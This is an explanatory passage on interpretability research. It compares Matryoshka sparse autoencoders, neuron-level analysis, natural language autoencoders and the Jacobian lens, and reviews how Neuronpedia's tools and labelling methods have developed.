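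*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on Gemma 2 2B with about 40 active latents per token, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent for each first letter, while the other SAE typically used three. But it explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

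Whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting is an open question, according to McDougall and colleagues. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same latents from one run to the next. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained from different random starting points, so researchers can measure how many latents recur. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes another defect, hedging, in which a small dictionary mixes related concepts that it has no room to separate. In toy models, hedging and absorption pull a latent's encoder in opposite directions, so fixing one could worsen the other.

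### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model, so nobody has to train them separately or choose how many there should be. Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field had misread this evidence. A famous example from an image model showed a car concept apparently spread across neurons for dogs, as if the network had stored it there for later use. Cammarata, who helped find it, now says no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. Many strange mixtures instead have an ordinary history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

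In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative extreme) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. The percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

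In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues ran follow-up experiments on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from a small number of strong activations. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

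The researchers also replaced strong activations with values simulated from the description, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron. This test is more demanding than detection because the description has to be accurate enough for the model to keep working.

The 95% figure is not directly comparable with the roughly 75% for labels on Gemma 2 9B, because the models and test passages were different and the agents ran experiments, whereas the explainer for Gemma read a fixed set of passages. The SAGE study found that agents improved labels for Gemma Scope latents too. The base-rate problem also applies here. Even if the label were right for 95% of passages where the neuron fired strongly and 95% of those where it didn't, a neuron that fired strongly in one passage out of 100 would have a label that gave about five false alarms for every correct one.

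Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of Gemma 3 4B is more useful for judging Gemma Scope because it compared neurons with Gemma Scope 2's latents in the same model. The neurons matched the latents only at their strongest activations, which fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that descriptions work best for strong activations.

Neurons may also be practical for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs did, with circuits of about 100 neurons. If this holds for Gemma, an attribution graph might not need transcoders or error nodes.

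But a browser of MLP neurons can't replace the pages for the residual stream, which has no neurons. Researchers found the latents for known and unknown names there.

### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor and don't use a list of units. A user gets a few sentences about one token in one text, so they don't have to choose a dictionary width or look up a label. Kantamneni is also a lead author of this work.

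The new risk is a fluent description that is partly false. Suppose an activation represents cooking and the description mentions a French chef. If the word "French" does little harm to the reconstruction, training barely penalizes the verbalizer for including it. A user could delete the word and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it doesn't, the reconstruction provides no evidence for that detail. A description also has no page of top activations that would let a reader compare it with other texts.

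The Jacobian lens, by Gurnee and colleagues, reached Neuronpedia in July 2026. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says it shows the concepts that a model "holds in mind" at each token. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If *F* stands for the model's later layers, then

$$F(h + \epsilon) \approx F(h) + J\epsilon$$

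A lens based on derivatives can take account of later layers, which the lists of top logits on feature pages ignore. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes. For a function that squares its input, the derivative at 3 is 6. If the input increases by 0.1, the derivative predicts a change of 0.6, and the true change is 0.61. If the input increases by 3, it predicts 18, but the true change is 27. The lens could therefore misjudge a concept that is strongly present. The phrase "holds in mind" may also lead users to assume that the model is using every listed concept, which they would have to test by intervening.

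### How Neuronpedia followed the field

Neuronpedia has quickly added other things to browse since it turned to SAEs in 2024, as the dates of its blog posts show.

| Date of post | Addition |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Attribution graphs |
| January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders |
| June 2026 | More than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens |
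| November 2026 | 8.6 million neurons from nine models |

The documentation now puts the number of models with neurons at ten. It still lists SAEs first among the site's tools, and the May and June 2026 posts both announced new SAEs. Researchers are also still developing SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work by its fellows on "turn-averaged" SAEs.

### Which labelling problems carry over to neurons

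Feature splitting of the kind Leask and colleagues studied does not affect neurons, because a model has a fixed set of them. Absorption should also matter less, since it comes from the sparsity penalty in SAE training. But different models can divide concepts differently. In Cammarata's image models, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds.

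Labels based on the strongest examples are at least as risky for neurons as for latents. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. In Neuronpedia's usual Gemma 2 sample, that would be about 94,000 activations at each extreme, of which a page's top passages would show only a tiny share. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and steam engines, which the top passages could miss.

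What makes a unit fire can also still differ from what it promotes. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when "boat" was about to come next. The labelling tool had used only the preceding text. Neuronpedia's older method made the same mistake with the Gemma latent that Lin later labelled "say 8".

It can be harder to write one short label for a neuron than for a latent, because a neuron's two extremes may need separate descriptions and some neurons have several roles. *NeuronScope* (2026) therefore separates a neuron's activations into groups, describes each group and revises the descriptions after testing them. In three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than labels written in a single pass.

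Coverage is also a problem. If each of Neuronpedia's 1.3 million community explanations describes one neuron, at most 15% of the site's neurons have an explanation.
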